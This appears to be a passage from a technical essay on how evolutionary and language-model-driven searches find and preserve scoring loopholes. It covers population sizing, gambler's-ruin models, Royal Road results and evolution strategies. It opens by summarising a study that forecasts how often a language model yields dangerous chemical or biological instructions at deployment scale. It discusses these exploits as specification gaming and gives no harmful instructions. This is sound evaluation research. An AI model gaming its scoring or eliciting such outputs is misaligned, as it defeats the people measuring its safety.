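The rule of three treats every clean draw alike, but some may have come closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures in a large deployment from a small test. For each query, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. A query that almost always gets a safe answer may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. The forecast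 then takes four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

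Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but it does not guarantee one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

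They also calculated the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each query gets one answer. This chance can be high even if each query's elicitation probability is low, because many small probabilities add up.

In a search where a language model writes the candidates, the direct counterpart to the elicitation probability is the chance that a given prompt produces a program that uses the loophole. A classical genetic algorithm has no such counterpart, because a given string of bits either is an exploit or isn't. An experimenter could measure the chance for a known loophole by drawing many programs from each prompt. The forecast could then show how often that exploit will appear in a bigger search, but it would give no information about loopholes that nobody has thought to check for.

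### Where the analogy with fitness exploits fails

The sum, the rule of three and the two language-model studies all assume that the probabilities stay fixed during sampling. This holds for a random starting population and for repeated draws from the same model with the same prompt, but selection and breeding change the probabilities in every generation.

Adaptive sampling can make forecasts of a fuzzer's progress too low. The fuzzer AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and mutates them further. In one of Böhme's examples, AFL had covered 70.5% of a program's statements after ten minutes, and the forecast for fifteen minutes was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, and Böhme attributes the jump to adaptive sampling. Most of his other forecasts for the same program were within one percentage point.

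Evolutionary search usually selects for whatever scores best, whereas a fuzzer like AFL rewards behaviour it has not seen before. Once one exploit has taken over the population, most new candidates are variants of it, so the search may find fewer different loopholes than the sum predicts. Selection can also lead to an exploit that random sampling would practically never produce, as with the string of 100 ones. Similarly, Jones and colleagues point out that optimising for bad behaviour during testing can find cases too rare ever to arise in ordinary use. A low sampling probability is therefore reassuring only if no path of rising scores leads to the exploit.

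Faults are also much easier to count in fuzzing than loopholes are in evolutionary search. A crash is visible, and a tool can often identify the fault that caused it. A fitness exploit looks like a success, so a search may find many more loopholes than anyone notices. To use the Good–Turing estimate, someone must also decide whether two high-scoring candidates use the same loophole.

If an experimenter keeps only the best candidate, a new loophole matters only when it outscores the earlier ones. In the log-scale example, going from 10,000 to 100,000 draws raises the expected number of loopholes from 22.5 to 32.5. If a loophole's score is unrelated to its rarity, the chance that one of the ten new loopholes outscores all the earlier ones is about 31%. That chance is higher if rare loopholes tend to score better than common ones, and lower if the score has a maximum that a common loophole already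 reaches.

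## Whether a sampled exploit survives selection

An exploit in the starting population must usually survive selection to be found, unless the experimenter saves every candidate. A single copy often disappears even though it raises the score, because the candidate carrying it may be poor in other ways.

### How a better setting loses a comparison

Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of the points from its 21 parts, and in one part the exploit earns 5 points more than the next best setting. If a candidate with the exploit faces an opponent with the next best setting and earns 12 points less on the other 20 parts, it loses the tournament by 7 points, and selection removes the exploit along with the candidate.

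Goldberg and Rudnick, in *Genetic Algorithms and the Variance of Fitness*, identified this kind of variation as a main reason why populations of modest size misjudge building blocks. Goldberg, Deb and Clark (1992), in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, called it collateral noise and built a model of population size around it. They considered two candidates, one with the best setting of a part and one with the second best. The win probability, the chance that the candidate with the best setting scores higher, is

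w = Φ( d / (σ√(2(m − 1))) )

- d is the difference in average score between candidates with the best setting and candidates with the second best.
- σ is the standard deviation of one part's contribution to the score when its setting is random.
- m is the number of parts.
- Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ(0) is 50%.

The square root appears because the noise variances of the parts add, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of parts. Each of the other m − 1 parts contributes a variance of σ² to a candidate's score, and the difference between two candidates' scores has twice the variance of either score. With many parts, this difference is approximately normal by the central limit theorem.

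With 21 parts, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √40 × σ, or about 6.3σ. An exploit with an advantage of d = σ wins 56% of its comparisons, and one with d = 10σ wins 94%. With 201 parts, those figures fall to 52% and 69%.

### The 1992 population-sizing equation

Noise does less damage when a population holds many copies of each setting, because good and bad surroundings average out. Sastry and colleagues set out how Goldberg, Deb and Clark turned this into a population size. A random population has about N/2^k copies of any k-bit setting, and averaging over them divides the variance of the comparison by N/2^k. The advantage d must then equal z standard deviations of the averaged difference, where a standard normal variable exceeds z with probability α, the acceptable chance of a wrong choice. Solving for N gives

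N = 2c · 2^k · (m − 1) · σ²/d²

where c = z². If α is 10%, c is about 1.64. For a four-bit exploit with m = 21 and d = σ, the equation gives a population of about 1,050.

The equation assumes that the search always converges on whichever setting selection favours in the first generation. This is pessimistic when selection first favours the wrong setting, because the search may still recover. Goldberg and colleagues found that the algorithm usually did at least as well as the equation predicted on five test functions.

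The equation can also underestimate the population needed, because it models whether selection favors the exploit but not whether the population contains it in the first place. For a four-bit exploit with d = 10σ, it gives a population of 11. A random population of that size has only about a 51% chance of containing the exploit, so it cannot keep the risk of failure to 10%.

### Selection as a gambler's game

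In 1997, Harik, Cantú-Paz, Goldberg and Miller replaced the single decision with a long sequence of decisions. Their model, which Cantú-Paz describes in detail, borrows from the gambler's-ruin problem, in which a gambler bets against an opponent one unit at a time until one of them has all the money.

1. The model follows one part of the candidate and counts the copies of its best setting in the population. This count is the gambler's capital.
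2. The starting stake is the expected supply, N/2^k.
3. Selection compares one pair of candidates at a time, one with the best setting and one with its closest rival. The count rises by one with probability w and falls by one with probability 1 − w.
4. The game ends when the count reaches 0 or N. At 0 the setting is extinct, and without mutation it cannot return. At N every candidate has it.

These end points are the model's two absorbing barriers. Let r = (1 − w)/w, the odds of a loss against a win. From a stake of x copies, the chance of filling the population is

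(1 − r^x) / (1 − r^N)

When w is above one half, r is below 1 and the denominator is close to 1 unless the population is tiny. The chance of success is then about 1 − r^x, so a single copy succeeds with probability of about 1 − r, and each additional copy multiplies the chance of ruin by r.

How much a small advantage helps therefore depends on how many copies the better setting starts with. Lobo gives an example with w = 0.51. Starting with five copies in a population of ten, the better setting takes over 55% of the time. Starting with 500 in a population of 1,000, it takes over more than 99.99% of the time. By the same formula, a single copy in a population of 1,000 has a 4% chance of taking over.

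To get a population size, Harik and colleagues set the chance of failure to α and solved for N:

N = 2^k · ln α / ln r ≈ 2^(k−1) · ln(1/α) · σ√(π(m − 1)) / d

The approximation holds when the advantage is small compared with the noise. For the four-bit exploit with d = σ, the exact version gives about 146 candidates, compared with 1,050 from the 1992 equation. The newer model gives a smaller number because it accounts for the search recovering from early mistakes. Quadrupling m − 1 or halving d also only doubles the population in the newer model, whereas either change quadruples it in the 1992 equation.

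Step 3 is a simplification, since many real comparisons involve two candidates with the same setting and leave the count unchanged. In *Analysis of a Non-Generational Mutationless Evolutionary Algorithm for Separable Fitness Functions*, Rudolph showed that these comparisons delay the end of the game but do not change the odds of winning it. His proof covers an algorithm that assembles each new candidate by drawing every part at random from the whole population, and it uses a separate random walk for each part to give a lower bound on the chance of success. When the score counts the ones in a string of 100 bits, his lower bound on w is 0.556, almost the same as the 0.5565 from the formula with Φ. He leaves open why the model also fits algorithms that replace a whole generation at once.

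### Experiments with the model

Cantú-Paz tested the predictions on problems with known parts. For each population size, he ran a genetic algorithm 100 times with pairwise tournaments and no mutation. Each run continued until all candidates were identical, and he recorded the share of parts that ended with the best setting.

In the easiest problem, the score was the number of 1s in a string. A harder problem joined 20 traps of four bits each. A trap with all 0s scores 3, and the score drops by one point for each 1 added, reaching 0 at three 1s, but four 1s score 4. A search that starts from all 0s and changes one bit at a time therefore has to pass through lower scores to reach the best setting. The hardest problem joined ten traps of eight bits each. The last two columns of this table show the results of the two sizing equations for his parameters, with a target of 90% of parts correct.

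| Problem | Win probability | Population, gambler's-ruin model | Population, 1992 equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones in 100 bits | 0.557 | 20 | 160 |
| 20 four-bit traps | 0.559 | 160 | 1,200 |
| 10 eight-bit traps | 0.563 | 2,300 | 16,500 |

The win probabilities are nearly equal, so the hundredfold difference in population size comes almost entirely from supply. In experiments with populations of up to about 4,000, the share of correct parts closely matched the gambler's-ruin prediction on all three problems. The 1992 model greatly underestimated this share, especially for small populations.

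The model fit a little less well for strings of 500 bits. It treats the parts as independent, which requires crossover to mix settings thoroughly across the population. In a long string, a poor setting can spread because it occurs in the same candidates as a good one, an effect called hitchhiking.

Cantú-Paz also reduced the value of every tenth bit to 0.8 or 0.6 points. The model correctly predicted that these bits would need larger populations, but overestimated how much larger. He suggests the likely reason is that the more valuable bits settle first, so they add little noise while the others settle. Lobo makes the same point about ordinary runs. The population's scores vary less as it converges, so w rises during the run, but the model keeps w fixed at its starting value.

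This improvement helps a rare exploit less, because the exploit is most likely to die out at the start. With one copy, m = 21 and d = σ, the model gives a 78% chance of extinction. The exploit loses its first comparison 44% of the time, which accounts for more than half of that risk.

### Combining supply with survival

The gambler's-ruin model assumes that every starting population contains exactly the expected number of copies. This works well for a building block with dozens of copies, but badly for a rare exploit. If the expected number is 0.1, with m = 21 and d = 10σ, the formula gives a 24% chance of success, even though only 9.5% of starting populations contain the exploit.

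Averaging over the actual number of copies removes the error. The result below is an original calculation based on the gambler's-ruin model and does not come from the published papers. When an exploit is rare, the number of copies in a random population approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If its mean is x and the population is large enough for r^N to be negligible, the chance that the exploit takes over is

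Σ e^(−x) · (x^j/j!) · (1 − r^j) = 1 − e^(−x(1 − r))

where the sum runs over every possible number of copies, j. The chance that the starting population contains at least one copy is 1 − e^(−x), so each expected copy now counts as only 1 − r of a copy.

The table gives the chance of takeover with 21 parts. Its last column gives the chance that the exploit is present to begin with, which is the upper limit on the chance of takeover.

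| Expected copies | d = 0.3σ | d = σ | d = 3σ | d = 10σ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 7% | 20% | 41% | 61% | 63% |
| 3 | 20% | 49% | 80% | 94% | 95% |
| 10 | 52% | 89% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one expected copy in the starting population, an exploit worth 10σ has a 61% chance of taking over. An exploit that never lost a comparison would have only a 63% chance, because the other 37% of starting populations don't contain it. The main limit on an exploit with such a large advantage is therefore whether the starting population contains it. An exploit worth σ has a 20% chance with the same expected supply, so noise eliminates it from about two-thirds of the populations that start with it.

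To reach a given chance of takeover, the population must be 1/(1 − r) times as large as it would need to be if every sampled exploit survived. A 63% chance with a ten-bit exploit requires about 1,090 candidates at d = 10σ, 4,600 at d = σ and 14,000 at d = 0.3σ. Doubling the population still raises the chance by at most 25 percentage points, but the smaller d is, the larger the population must be before doubling adds that much.

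Population size affects the number of copies of an exploit far more than it affects each copy's chance of surviving. Rudolph's *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules* analyses tournaments that sometimes pick the wrong winner. If errors occur less than half the time, the chance that a single best candidate takes over approaches 1 − r as the population grows, where r is again the odds of an error. Population genetics has a similar result. The Panda's Thumb's *Gambler's Ruin is Darwin's Gain* (2008) describes a case in which about 49 advantageous mutations disappear for each one that spreads to the whole population. Each advantageous mutation is still nearly 40,000 times as likely to spread as a mutation with no effect.

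### Larger populations favour whatever scores best

The advantage d is a difference in score, so these models apply equally to exploits and intended solutions. Suppose that in the four-bit traps in Cantú-Paz's experiments, all ones is a loophole and all zeros is what the designer wanted. The model predicts that the loophole wins in about 38% of the parts with a population of 32, and in 90% with a population of 160. The smaller population reaches the intended setting more often only because it loses the exploit more often. If all ones is the intended solution instead, the same figures mean that the larger population more often avoids settling on a loophole worth 3 points.

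Goldberg and colleagues describe the population size given by the sizing equation as a rough boundary. In smaller populations, the search makes many wrong decisions and chance largely determines the result. In larger ones, the search reliably distinguishes high-scoring building blocks from low-scoring ones.

Suppose a part has two settings left, the exploit and the intended one, and each occupies half of the population. With m = 21, an exploit that scores σ more than the intended setting wins 78% of the time in a population of ten and almost always in a population of 100. An exploit that scores σ less still wins 22% of the time in the population of ten, but only about once in 300,000 runs in the population of 100. A larger population therefore protects very effectively against exploits that score slightly below the intended solution, but makes it very hard to avoid those that score slightly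 above it.

If the exploit and the intended setting tie, as they often do when the score has a maximum, w is one half and neither has an advantage. Each setting's chance of taking over then equals its starting share, so an exploit with three times as many copies as the intended setting takes over 75% of the time. A bigger population makes both settings more likely to be present but does not change the odds between them.

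### Elitism and replacement rules

Many algorithms use elitism, which copies the best candidate unchanged into the next generation. An exploit in that candidate survives as long as the candidate remains the best. But elitism doesn't protect exploits in other candidates, and even a valuable exploit may not make its candidate the best. For example, with 21 parts, an exploit that adds 10σ to an otherwise average candidate puts it ahead of about 98.7% of ordinary candidates, but in a population of 1,000, about 13 would still score higher.

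Without elitism, even the highest-scoring candidate can be lost, and the risk depends on how the algorithm chooses which candidate to overwrite. Rudolph considers a rule that draws two candidates and copies the better one over a random member of the population. This rule loses the best candidate in almost half of all runs, even when scores contain no noise. A lone best candidate is about twice as likely to be copied as to be overwritten, so r is about one half. If a second tournament picks the weaker of two candidates to overwrite, the chance of loss falls to the order of 1/N, and always overwriting the worst candidate eliminates the risk.

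If the best-scoring candidate is an exploit, a rule that reliably preserves the best candidate will preserve the exploit. Rudolph concludes that any rule that may lose the best candidate is questionable, which is sensible advice for someone who trusts the score.

Another safeguard is to reverse any replacement that removes the last copy of the best candidate. Rudolph proved in *Takeover Times of Noisy Non-Generational Selection Rules that Undo Extinction* that the best candidate is then certain to take over the population. For the rules he studied, this takes on the order of N log N replacements on average in a population of size N, provided that selection favors the better candidate more often than the worse one. With random replacement in a population of 100, his formula gives about 1,000 replacements, equivalent to ten generations. The safeguard assumes that the algorithm can identify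 the best candidate. If the scoring is noisy, it may protect one that scored well by luck.

### Noisy scores and larger tournaments

Some fitness functions give the same candidate different scores on different occasions, for example because they run a simulation with random starting conditions. If this scoring noise has variance v, the win probability becomes

w = Φ( d / √(2((m − 1)σ² + v)) )

Cantú-Paz tested this by adding noise to the count of ones in a 100-bit string. He set the noise variance v to zero, then to the variance of the population's true scores, then to twice that variance, and the results matched the predictions well. According to the formula, getting 90% of the bits right at these three noise levels takes populations of about 20, 28 and 34, respectively.

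Noisy scoring also slightly reduces the chance that an exploit takes over. For an exploit with m = 21 and one expected copy, scoring noise equal to the noise from the other 20 parts lowers that chance from 20% to 15% at d = σ and from 61% to 57% at d = 10σ. Averaging repeated scores makes selection more accurate but removes this protection, so it helps the exploit as well as the intended solution.

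The calculation also depends on tournament size because, as Miller and Goldberg explain in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, selection pressure rises with the number of competitors. Cantú-Paz allows for this by subtracting a fixed amount from d, about 0.67σ for tournaments of four and 1.15σ for tournaments of eight. His experiments with the count of ones supported the correction, but in that problem d is 2σ. For an exploit with d = σ, the correction for a tournament of eight would turn the advantage into a disadvantage, which cannot be right because adding points to a candidate never makes it less likely to win. The correction is therefore unreliable for exploits with small d in large tournaments.

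### Where the other assumptions fail

The models add up the contributions of separate, equally sized parts, but many exploits override the rest of the score. Collateral noise has almost no effect on such an exploit, so w is close to 1 and survival depends mainly on supply and the replacement rule. An exploit may instead raise the score only when other parts have particular settings, in which case its average advantage is small while those settings are rare.

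Cantú-Paz reports that the gambler's-ruin model also appeared accurate when the parts overlapped, in experiments with traps that shared some of their bits.

More seriously, the models ignore damage from crossover. In the experiments, the bits of each trap were next to each other, and Cantú-Paz chose a form of crossover that would not break them too often. The bits of a real exploit could be anywhere in the string. A single random cut in an 80-bit string splits a given run of four adjacent bits about 4% of the time, but it always separates the first bit from the last. An exploit that needs both of those bits survives only if the other parent supplies the missing one.

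Uniform crossover, which decides separately for each bit whether to swap it, can be much more destructive. If an exploit needs ten exact bits and the other parent differs at five of them, the chance that either offspring has all ten is only 1 in 16. Pairwise tournaments can at most double the expected number of copies of a rare exploit in each generation, so an exploit that crossover destroys in more than half of its matings will tend to die out, however high its fitness, unless elitism or mutation maintains it.

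The no-mutation assumption similarly affects the predictions for a lost exploit, because mutation could produce the exploit again after its count falls to zero.

Evolved programs need another adjustment because some of their code may be idle. Sastry and colleagues extended the 1992 equation to tree-shaped programs by replacing the number of parts with the average number of active fragments in a tree. They divided the required population by the expected number of places for a fragment in each tree and by the chance that a fragment is active when present. Idle code therefore reduces the noise from the rest of the program but gives selection fewer chances to act on the exploit. While an exploit is in a branch that never runs, its survival depends on the rest of the program and on luck.

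## Narrow peaks that cannot be assembled from parts

The gambler's-ruin model and the other sizing models assume that a high-scoring candidate consists of short pieces, each of which raises the score separately. Many exploits raise the score only when they are complete. Crossover then has no useful pieces to combine, so the search must either produce the whole exploit at once or reach it from a nearby candidate that already scores well.

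### The Royal Road experiments

Genetic algorithms have done worse than their designers expected even on problems whose solutions can be assembled from parts. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, built a problem that was supposed to suit them. A string of 64 bits earned 8 points for each of its eight blocks that contained only ones. It earned bonuses for each complete pair of neighbouring blocks, each complete half and the complete string, for a maximum of 256 points.

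A population of 128 found the all-ones string in an average of 590 generations with crossover and 1,022 without it. A hill climber, which alters a single string step by step, never found the all-ones string or scored above 38% of the maximum in 50 runs of 256,000 evaluations each.

The genetic algorithm was faster without the bonuses for pairs and halves, taking only 427 generations. With the bonuses, a string with a complete pair scored so much more than its rivals that its copies took over within a few generations. Any zeros elsewhere in the string hitchhiked with the pair, and the population lost blocks that other strings had completed.

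A different hill climber then reversed the main result. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest used a simpler version called R1, with 8 points per block and no bonuses. Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm averaged 61,334 evaluations and random-mutation hill climbing averaged 6,179. Random-mutation hill climbing flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. Two hill climbers that accepted only improvements never succeeded within 256,000 evaluations.

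Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, attribute the difference to the problem's plateaus, regions where all neighbouring strings have the same score. A block with seven ones scores no higher than a block with none, so most single flips leave the score unchanged. A hill climber that accepts these flips wanders across the plateau until it happens to complete a block, while one that accepts only improvements gets stuck.

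For m blocks of k bits, the expected time for random-mutation hill climbing is about

T · m · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

where T is the time needed to complete a single block on its own. With k = 8, T is about 301 evaluations, and eight blocks take about 6,550, close to the measured average. The last block alone accounts for about 2,410 of these evaluations, because seven of every eight flips land in blocks that are already complete.

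By the same reasoning, this hill climber also takes about 2,410 evaluations to find an isolated exploit that needs eight exact bits in a 64-bit string, if nothing else affects the score. Drawing fresh random strings takes an average of only 256, because each new string redraws all eight bits at once. When the fitness landscape is otherwise flat, a large random starting population is therefore a better way to look for a short exploit than a long walk from one candidate.

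Mitchell and colleagues described an idealised genetic algorithm that also benefits from fresh samples and is given the blocks in advance. It draws random strings and copies each newly found block into a saved string. By their formula, it would solve R1 in about 700 evaluations. A real genetic algorithm can come closer to this if the population is large enough, and selection slow enough, to keep its candidates different from one another. On R4, a 128-bit problem designed with slower selection in mind, a population of 500 reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the hill climber, and much sooner. Neither reached the fourth level within a million evaluations.

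### The dispute over building blocks

The Royal Road results cast doubt on the building-block hypothesis, which holds that genetic algorithms work by finding short, high-scoring patterns and combining them into longer ones. In *The Royal Road Not Taken*, Howard and Sheppard (2004) note that many studies found genetic algorithms slower than random-mutation hill climbing on these problems, and that researchers disagreed about why.

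Burjorjee (2008), in *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis*, objects to what the hypothesis assumes about fitness functions. It assumes that short patterns with above-average scores are abundant, and that combining a few of them often raises the score further and rarely lowers it. It also assumes that the same holds when those combinations are combined. Burjorjee argues that this is far too much to expect when designers choose encodings ad hoc for problems they don't understand well.

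He adds that practical populations rarely exceed 1,000 candidates, so useful patterns must also score far enough above average to stand out from sampling error. He claims that defenders of the hypothesis have not addressed this problem, but he overlooks the 1992 population-sizing equation. However, that equation takes the advantage d as given, so it does not show that real problems contain patterns with a large enough d.

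Goldberg replied that engineers don't need a proof. Aeroplanes fly although nobody has formally proved that they do, and he saw no reason to hold genetic algorithms to a stricter standard. Holland argued that building blocks are everywhere, such as the atoms in molecules and the gears in engines. Burjorjee finds this too vague to refute. Burjorjee's earlier paper, *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007), also quotes Holland's concession that years of investigation had yielded only limited information about how well simple genetic algorithms exploit building blocks.

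Watson gives a more technical defence of crossover in *Analysis of recombinative algorithms on a non-separable building-block problem*. He grants that hill climbers beat genetic algorithms when a problem splits into separate blocks of adjacent bits. In his problem, H-IFF, the value of one block depends on the contents of others. Algorithms that only mutate face an exponential number of local peaks, while crossover always has a rising path to the top. An ordinary genetic algorithm solves H-IFF if its population stays diverse, but recombination can fail if every candidate shares the same value at even one position.

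In *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, Sudholt (2014) proved a more modest benefit of crossover on the problem of counting ones. Adding crossover to a broad class of genetic algorithms makes them at least twice as fast as any algorithm that uses only standard mutation, apart from small terms. His experiments found similar gains on Royal Road problems. The proof requires populations of moderate size, because a very large population is slow to build on each improvement.

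These defences show that crossover can help when a score rewards the parts of a solution. They don't make the sizing equations useful for an exploit whose parts earn no reward. A designer would have to treat the whole exploit as one building block, and the population needed to supply that block doubles with each additional bit.

### One hundred peaks in random places

Lobo and Lima (2006), in *On the utility of the multimodal problem generator*, tested a genetic algorithm on a problem with unrelated peaks. The generator picks P random 100-bit strings as peaks and gives each one a height. Any other string belongs to the peak it differs from in the fewest positions, with ties going to the higher peak. A string's score is the share of its bits that match its peak, multiplied by that peak's height.

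The highest peak scores 1.0, and the others decrease in height in equal steps. Lobo and Lima numbered the peaks starting with 0 for the highest. They used pairwise tournaments, crossover with probability 0.7 and a mutation rate of one bit in 100. They followed single runs of a population of 100 on problems with two, ten and 100 peaks.

With two peaks, 58 candidates started near the higher one and 42 near the lower. By generation 6 all were near the higher peak, although the best still differed from it in 27 bits. With ten peaks, the population again settled on the highest one at around generation 10. With 100 peaks, the population had gathered around peak 7 by generation 16. It reached that peak's score of 0.965 by generation 70 and stayed near it until the run ended at 30,000 evaluations.

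Running the search longer would hardly have helped, because two random strings of 100 bits differ in about 50 positions. A candidate on peak 7 would have to change about 50 particular bits at once to reach peak 0. Crossover between two candidates near peak 7 only produces more candidates near peak 7.

Lobo and Lima then doubled the population repeatedly from 100 to 51,200, with 100 runs at each size. They stopped a run when it found the highest peak or when the whole population had gathered around another peak. Larger populations found the highest peak more often, but even a population of 51,200 found it in only 65% of runs.

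A hill climber that restarted from a new random string whenever it got stuck found the highest peak in all 100 of its runs. It averaged about 53 restarts and 22,779 evaluations per run. The largest population uses more than twice that many evaluations in its first generation alone. If that population took 70 generations to climb, as the population of 100 did, one run would use about 3.6 million evaluations.

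### Why the size of the basin matters more than the height of the peak

A restarting hill climber finds an exploit once one of its starts falls in the exploit's basin of attraction. As with random draws, if a share b of starts leads to the exploit, R climbs find it with probability 1 − (1 − b)^R, and the average number needed is 1/b. The height of the peak does not affect these figures if the basin stays the same size, but a basin one-tenth the size takes ten times as many climbs on average.

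Lobo and Lima expected an average of P/2 restarts, which would be right for a search that never visited the same peak twice. Independent restarts can revisit peaks, so finding the highest of 100 peaks with equal basins would take about 100 climbs on average. The measured average of 53 suggests that about 1.9% of starts led to the highest peak, rather than 1%. The rule for ties probably explains part of the difference, because a hill climber on the border between two basins moves towards the higher peak.

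Each climb took about 430 evaluations. At that rate, 200 climbs would use 86,000 evaluations and have about a 98% chance of finding the highest peak. The population of 51,200 would use that many evaluations before finishing its second generation.

With 51,200 candidates and 100 peaks, about 512 candidates start near each peak, including the highest. But selection acts on differences between peaks while every candidate is still far from a summit. A random string matches its nearest peak in about 62 or 63 bits, give or take two. The highest peak is only about 0.005 higher than the next, and at that distance the difference affects fitness about as much as a third of a matching bit. By a normal approximation, a random candidate near the highest peak beats one near the second highest only about 54% of the time.

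Crossover makes the search harder because parents from different basins tend to produce children that are close to neither peak. Once the population has converged on one basin, all its candidates climb the same peak, which a single hill climber could do with a small fraction of the evaluations. Restarting the hill climber uses the evaluations saved to try other basins.

The height of an exploit matters in a population search if it also raises scores on the lower slopes. If the highest peak in this problem scored 2.0 instead of 1.0, a typical candidate in its basin would start with a score of about 1.25, above every other summit. Selection would strongly favour that candidate from the first generation, although crossover could still break it up. If an exploit's score rises only in the last few steps to the peak, its height does not give candidates lower in the basin this advantage.

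These results come from one arrangement of the 100 peaks, and Lobo and Lima do not say whether real problems resemble it. The problem also suits hill climbing because every basin slopes steadily to its peak. If an exploit were surrounded by flat ground, restarted hill climbing would waste most of its evaluations, and fresh random candidates would do better.

### Sharp peaks that mutation breaks

Even after a search reaches a narrow peak, mutation can keep pushing offspring off it. In biology, quasi-species theory predicts that selection then favours the group of related genotypes with the highest average rate of reproduction, even if a genotype outside the group reproduces faster. Wilke and colleagues tested this prediction in *Evolution of Digital Organisms at High Mutation Rates Leads to Survival of the Flattest* (2001), with small self-copying computer programs that competed for space.

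Wilke and colleagues evolved 40 pairs of populations of self-copying programs. Each pair came from the same ancestor, and the mutation rate was four times as high in one population as in the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, but in all 12 cases the slower one won once the rate was high enough. The slower programs occupied lower but flatter fitness peaks, so mutation damaged fewer of their offspring.

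The size of this effect is easy to calculate for an exploit. Suppose that a fast candidate depends on all 100 of its bits and leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as a rival that depends on only ten. Mutation flips each bit with probability u, and damaged copies of either candidate die out. The numbers of intact offspring then compare as

1.5 · (1 − u)^100 against (1 − u)^10

The fast candidate wins if u is below about 0.45% and loses if it is higher. This threshold does not depend on population size. A larger population only makes the result more predictable, so above the threshold it is more likely to lose the fragile exploit.

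Tournament selection has a similar threshold. Pairwise tournaments at most double an exploit's copies each generation, so the exploit tends to die out if mutation breaks more than half of them. At a mutation rate of 1% per bit, each copy of a 100-bit exploit leaves an average of 0.73 intact copies in the next generation. The exploit dies out after an average of fewer than four copies in total, however large the population. Each copy of a ten-bit exploit leaves about 1.8, so that exploit can spread. These figures assume no elitism.

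A larger population still produces a fragile exploit more often by chance. An experimenter who saves the best candidate ever scored may therefore find more of these exploits in a bigger search, even though none of them takes over the population.

### How averaging passes over a narrow peak

Evolution strategies, another family of evolutionary searches, optimise partly for robustness. They usually work on lists of real numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. A typical modern version keeps a central point, draws random candidates around it, and moves the centre towards the better ones, rather than breeding from individual survivors.

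*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) explains why this favours broad peaks. An evolution strategy of this kind raises the average score of the whole cloud of candidates around the centre, whereas the finite-difference method makes tiny changes to a single point to estimate which direction raises that point's score. On a simulated humanoid walking task, the strategy's solutions withstood random changes to their parameters much better than equally good ones from a genetic algorithm or from TRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

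For a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w in n dimensions, the average score of a bell-shaped cloud centred on the peak is

h · (w / √(w² + σ²))^n

where σ is the width of the cloud. Suppose that the intended solution is a hill of height 1 and width 10, the exploit is a spike of height 5 and width 0.1, and σ is 1. In one dimension, the averages are 0.995 for the hill and 0.50 for the spike. In three dimensions they are 0.985 and 0.005. An exploit that scores five times as high as the intended solution has almost disappeared.

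Population size determines how closely each step follows this average. Suppose a strategy moves its centre to the average position of its candidates, weighted by their scores. One candidate in 1,000 lands on an exploit worth 5 points, and all others score 1.

1. With 20 candidates, only about 2% of generations contain the exploit, so most steps take no account of it.
2. When one of the 20 does land on it, that candidate has 5 of the 24 points in the generation. The centre moves about 21% of the way towards it, perhaps near enough for later candidates to hit it more often.
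3. With 20,000 candidates, about 20 land on the exploit in every generation. Together they have 100 of about 20,080 points, and the centre moves only 0.5% of the way.
4. The other candidates' scores usually pull the centre in some direction too. If they favour a broad hill elsewhere, the small pull towards the exploit is too weak to stop the centre from moving there.

The larger population therefore samples the exploit constantly but does not converge on it. An experimenter will have the exploit after the first generation if they keep the highest-scoring candidate, but will never see it if they keep only the final centre.

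Averaging does not always have this effect. If the strategy moves to the average of its ten best candidates whatever the population size, the 20 exploits among the 20,000 candidates fill all ten places, and the centre jumps onto the spike in a single generation. If it averages the best half instead, the 20 exploits are again a tiny share of the 10,000 selected. Many strategies use ranks rather than scores, so an exploit gets no extra weight for beating the next candidate by a huge margin.

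The search can also settle on the spike if the spike is high enough or the cloud shrinks. In the one-dimensional example, the spike's average exceeds the hill's once its height passes 10. In three dimensions, the height must reach about 1,000, which is possible only if the score isn't capped below that. If σ shrinks to 0.1 while the centre is on the original spike, the average there rises to about 3.5 in one dimension, so the search tends to stay there.

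Researchers disagree about how much smoothing happens in searches with many parameters. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that evolution strategies and finite differences become equivalent as the number of dimensions grows. It argues that evolution strategies probably succeed only when σ is small enough for the candidates to measure the slope at the centre, which would leave little smoothing. This argument is a judgement about what is likely, whereas the humanoid experiment measured robustness directly. For a narrow exploit, the size of the random changes relative to the peak's width matters more than which of the two methods makes them.

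### Larger populations in CMA-ES

CMA-ES is a widely used evolution strategy that adapts the size and shape of its cloud of candidate solutions as it searches. *Evaluating the CMA Evolution Strategy on Multimodal Test Functions* (Hansen and Kern, 2004) varied its population size on eight functions with many peaks. *A Restart CMA Evolution Strategy With Increasing Population Size* (Auger and Hansen, 2005) cites this work as showing that larger populations improve CMA-ES's performance on such functions.

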